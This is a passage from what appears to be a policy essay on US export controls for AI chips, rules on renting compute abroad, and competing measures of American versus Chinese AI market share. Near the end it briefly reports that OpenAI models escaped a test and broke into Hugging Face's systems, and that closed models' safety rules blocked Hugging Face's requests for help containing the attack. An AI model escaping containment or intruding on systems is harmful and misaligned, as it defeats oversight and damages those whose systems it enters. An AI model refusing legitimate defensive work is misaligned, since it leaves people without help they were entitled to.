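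Two days later Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He described software that Nvidia has built to help detect smuggling, but he was much less sure than Sacks had been in 2025, conceding that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex.

Checking on chips also achieves little if the government is slow to act on what it finds. Shilov (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List until late November 2026. Companies on the list cannot buy sensitive American technology without a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in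 relations with China.

Even then, Commerce left out a clause that would normally have stopped the company from buying weaker graphics chips too (Deutscher, 2026, *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*).

### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company can train a model on servers that stay where their owner promised to keep them. A company in Shanghai, for example, can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, so that only data crosses a border. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, complained to Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover this practice.

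BIS had paid more attention to Chinese companies that buy chips abroad than to those that rent access to them, for example from a Malaysian-owned data center. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses for Chinese companies' units outside China, and the bureau issued guidance on such units in May.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers rentals. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips, each with about the same processing score as an H100. The threshold allows ordinary business use and smaller research projects,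 but a Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model would soon exceed it.

Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the license requirement, because BIS adds together data centers that are linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies if an owner starts renting to Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already exceed the threshold for such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

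The threshold looks strict compared with the policy on direct sales. The US government had been willing to license a single Chinese company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, which is about 130 times the threshold in computing power.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sale. The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Sacks had attacked the Diffusion Rule, which put all five countries in its middle group. The new rule brings back license requirements for them, but not the caps on how much each country could buy.

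The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule on remote access, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) still commits the government to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", which was Sacks's aim.

Sacks's reasoning also supports an argument against the restriction. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes for CUDA, and the chips add to the American share of global compute, the measure Sacks proposed in June 2025. Without those chips, the developer has more reason to turn to Huawei. Scott has the opposite worry, though both may be right about what the developers are doing. He told the December hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed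 up work on their models.

### Bills in Congress

The House has passed Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced chips to China, have Commerce track chips to detect diversion, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

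## Does a high market share mean that the United States is winning?

Tim Scott was disagreeing with the White House when he said that the AI race was "not simply about market share". In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI and a colleague of Sacks, had said of winning the race that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. Krishnan meant more than one layer of AI technology, since he said at another event that month that the world should use American chips and American models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

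Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A count of the world's tokens would show whose AI people use, which a count of chips cannot. Nobody has such a count, because each company knows only its own traffic, and a business that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not report its use to anyone. A token count would also overstate the use of models that reason at length, which can produce thousands of tokens on a question that another model answers in fifty.

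### One data center, three market shares

Measures of market share can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American company owns a data center in Brazil full of Nvidia chips. Three quarters of the chips run a Chinese open-weight model and the rest run an American model. The Chinese model is smaller, so each chip running it produces three times as many tokens. Customers pay 12 times as much for each American token. The American model then produces 10% of the tokens but earns about 57% of the revenue.

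This data center is 100% American by computing power, which is the measure in Sacks's June 2025 test, and 10% American by tokens, which is the measure in Krishnan's. It is 57% American by what customers spend on the two models.

The price gap in the example is realistic. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the list price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at about a twelfth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

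### Chips and cloud services

The American lead is widest in chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centers, according to Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026). By that count, the American share was almost certainly above 80% before Sacks proposed that figure as a test.

However, most of those chips went to the United States. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which are the ones Sacks wanted to win over. Even if Huawei had supplied all of those countries' chips, American designs would still account for at least 72% of the world's computing power. The American share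 of global compute is therefore a poor measure of whether the rest of the world has adopted the American stack.

Epoch AI, a research group, also estimates who owns the chips by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

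The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, with a wide margin of error. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Each of these chips adds to the American share of the chip market.

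Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the overall cloud services market, Feldgoise and colleagues write. Chinese companies are further behind in AI cloud services. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 report from the research firm Rhodium Group, found that they had hardly any of the AI cloud market outside China. American AI companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centers in 2025.

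### Is Huawei a ready alternative?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Counting chips makes Huawei look bigger, because each of its chips is less powerful. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in China in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is four times the most that Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress Huawei would make that year, though the two figures may not cover the same products.

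Rhodium Group calculates that in 2027 China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. The number depends on what share of the processors work and how much factory capacity goes to making them. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and US rules bar its sale to China. A Chinese company, CXMT, aimed to start mass-producing this memory in 2026, but Rhodium considered its plans unproven.

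Huawei has sold few Ascend chips abroad so far. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns every Ascend chip to a Chinese owner, "absent evidence of significant sales outside China". In June 2026 Huawei was still only considering deploying the chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

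Malaysia could be the first real test, because no foreign government is known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. In September 2026 Malaysia's government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million project to keep national data under its own control, Bloomberg reported (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*). It had not yet announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Huawei was also competing to build a data center for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was working on a rival bid (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*).

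Sacks was right that Huawei wants these customers, but Malaysia does not fit his account of why a country would turn to Huawei. Washington had not refused to sell it chips. Until November 2026, most shipments of even the best American chips to Malaysia needed no license, which the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* criticizes. Malaysia wanted control over its data, and easier access to Nvidia chips would not by itself have provided that.

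Some critics also dispute that Huawei's exports would be bad for the United States. Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can make, so each chip sent to Malaysia leaves one fewer for a Chinese laboratory. In these critics' view, the race is to build the most capable AI, so it matters who has the computing power, not who sold it. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April 2026 that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and the race to human-level AI. Sacks's case is stronger if it also matters whose products the rest of the world builds on.

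### Whose models do people use?

At the model layer, the answer changes with the measure.

| What is counted | American | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, 2025 | 31% | 41% | Rhodium Group |
| Tokens sent through OpenRouter, May 2026 | at most 39% | about 61% | Wing VC |
| Monthly users of the world's top 20 AI apps, June 2026 | over 1.4 billion | about 1.3 billion | Rhodium Group |
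| AI revenue, October 2026 estimate | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | six leading companies: about a tenth as much | Epoch AI |

Hugging Face is a website for sharing open-weight models. Nobody can download the models behind ChatGPT or Claude there, so the first row leaves out America's most successful products. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion downloads in 2025 and that developers had used them to make over 100,000 new versions by March 2026.

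OpenRouter's figures come closest to the token count that Krishnan wanted. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies, which makes it popular with people who compare providers, but its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI. The app count, by contrast, includes too many people to measure use in third countries. ChatGPT had almost a billion monthly users, and ByteDance's Doubao, the largest Chinese app, had 324 million, most of them probably in China.

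American developers earn more than Chinese developers because customers still pay high prices for the best models. Chinese models are increasingly used for cheap, routine work, including by Airbnb and Coinbase in the United States, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026).

American data centers help Chinese models spread. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that the owners rent computing power to inference providers, which run models for other businesses, and that many of these providers offer Chinese models. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, serve DeepSeek's latest model. China could not supply this computing power with its own chips, because it cannot make enough even for its own companies. Each American data center that opens in Latin America or Southeast Asia can therefore also run Chinese models. Some of the money also reaches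 China. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it if they serve Kimi K3.

A defender of Sacks could reply that a customer in Jakarta would want the cheap Chinese model anyway. If it runs on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data center, American companies earn the money for the hardware instead of Huawei. That is a good reason to keep exporting chips, but relying on it means giving up half of what Krishnan asked for, that the world use American models too. American companies may also lose those hardware sales. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to try to turn the popularity of Chinese models into demand for Chinese-run data centers with Chinese chips.

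### How hard is it to switch?

Sacks's claim that early customers become locked in is strongest for chips. The software for Chinese chips is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

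Yet a government can force its companies to switch. IDC estimated that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, but TrendForce, another market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The two firms may define the market differently, so the size of the expected drop is uncertain. Few other governments could force such a switch, since most have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei.

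Switching cloud providers takes less work than switching chips, but a customer still has to move its data and rebuild whatever depends on the old provider's tools.

Models are much easier to replace. A program that uses a model over the internet sends text to an address, with an access key and the model's name. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so a developer can often switch by changing those three items in a few lines of code. It takes longer to check that the new model's answers are good enough and to reword instructions that it handles badly.

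Companies already switch to cheaper Chinese models. Rhodium Group reports that Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' requests to Chinese models by default. According to Quartz, Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built a product on a Kimi model that had done best in Cursor's own tests, at about a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Chinese developers could lose these customers too if a cheaper or better American model comes along.

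The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the best case that lock-in extends beyond chips. It points to mobile phones, where wider adoption by companies helped the European GSM standard beat an American rival that worked better. It also notes that popular free tools for AI developers use American products by default. PyTorch, the most widely used programming library for AI, relies on CUDA, and LangChain, a tool for building AI agents, is set up for OpenAI's models.

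The comparison with phones suits chips better than models. A phone that used the wrong standard could not connect to the network, but two companies can use different models and still exchange documents. Developers can also change LangChain's default setting.

Defaults matter more for consumers, who often leave them alone. In 2025 Transsion, Africa's largest phone company, built DeepSeek and Alibaba models into its phones. The America First Policy Institute says that over 40% of Africa's smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default, although the figure does not measure how many use it. Sacks's concern about arriving early applies here, but exporting Nvidia chips would not address it, because an American developer would have to make a deal with the phone company.

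### Does dependence give Washington influence?

Supporters of Sacks's policy also expect the spread of American technology to increase American influence. The institute argues that the US government can attach security rules to exports, such as requiring technology that verifies a chip's location. It also argues that China's influence will shrink where its products do not sell.

The US government has successfully used its control of chips to put pressure on other countries. Huawei tried to arrange small sales to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says those efforts "fizzled under the threat of US backlash". The US government has also made trade deals conditional on a promise to follow American export controls. This pressure works because a country that loses access to Nvidia has nowhere else to buy advanced chips in quantity. Rhodium expects the pressure to become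 less effective if China can make enough chips to compete.

Models already face that competition. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions abruptly cut off all users of Anthropic's Fable 5, Rhodium observed a backlash from companies and from middle powers worried about relying on American models. Open-weight models became more attractive as a result.

Hugging Face had a similar experience when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems. The company first tried closed models for help, but their safety rules blocked its requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers to contain the attack.

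The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends reassuring foreign buyers with data centers in their own countries and with confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. These measures would help a government that fears American spying, but not one that fears losing access to new chips or models, because the power to cut off access is the influence Washington hopes to gain. A more convincing promise not to use that power would leave the United States with less influence.

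### Sacks blames regulation for Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that people see), it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cost roughly 40% less.

Sacks responded the next day that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added. He told Axios that the United States would win if it stuck with Trump's policies, including support for exports.

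The evidence does not suggest that regulation explains Kimi K3's success. Anthropic had proposed a law letting the government block unsafe models only five weeks earlier, and a proposal could not have held back the American models that K3 beat. Data center bans had not left American developers with less computing power than Chinese ones, since the Americans had spent ten times as much the year before. K3's result was also narrower than Sacks's alarm suggests. Using Epoch AI's index of general ability, Rhodium Group found that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 had been American, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind.

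K3 succeeded partly because of good engineering. Rhodium reports that a new design feature made K3's training about 25% more efficient with very little extra computing. Ron Wright, the co-founder of an AI business coalition, argues in *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that American chip controls pushed Chinese developers to become this efficient.

But Moonshot probably had advanced American chips as well. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered traces of the random numbers that K3's weights started from and reproduced them on a Blackwell chip. The traces identify the hardware that generated those starting weights, so Moonshot probably, though not certainly, trained the model on Blackwells too. After K3 came out, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies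 rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also attributes Chinese progress in general to developers training their models on the answers of American ones. Both explanations favor tighter controls over lighter regulation.

Sacks has a better case about the future. Rhodium expects China to have more than twice as much electricity available for data centers as the United States in 2030, though China's less efficient chips would cancel much of that advantage. Bans on new American data centers would make it harder for the United States to keep its lead in computing power. Government restrictions have already hurt demand for American models, but the clearest example is the Fable 5 shutdown, which the Trump administration ordered under its export control powers.
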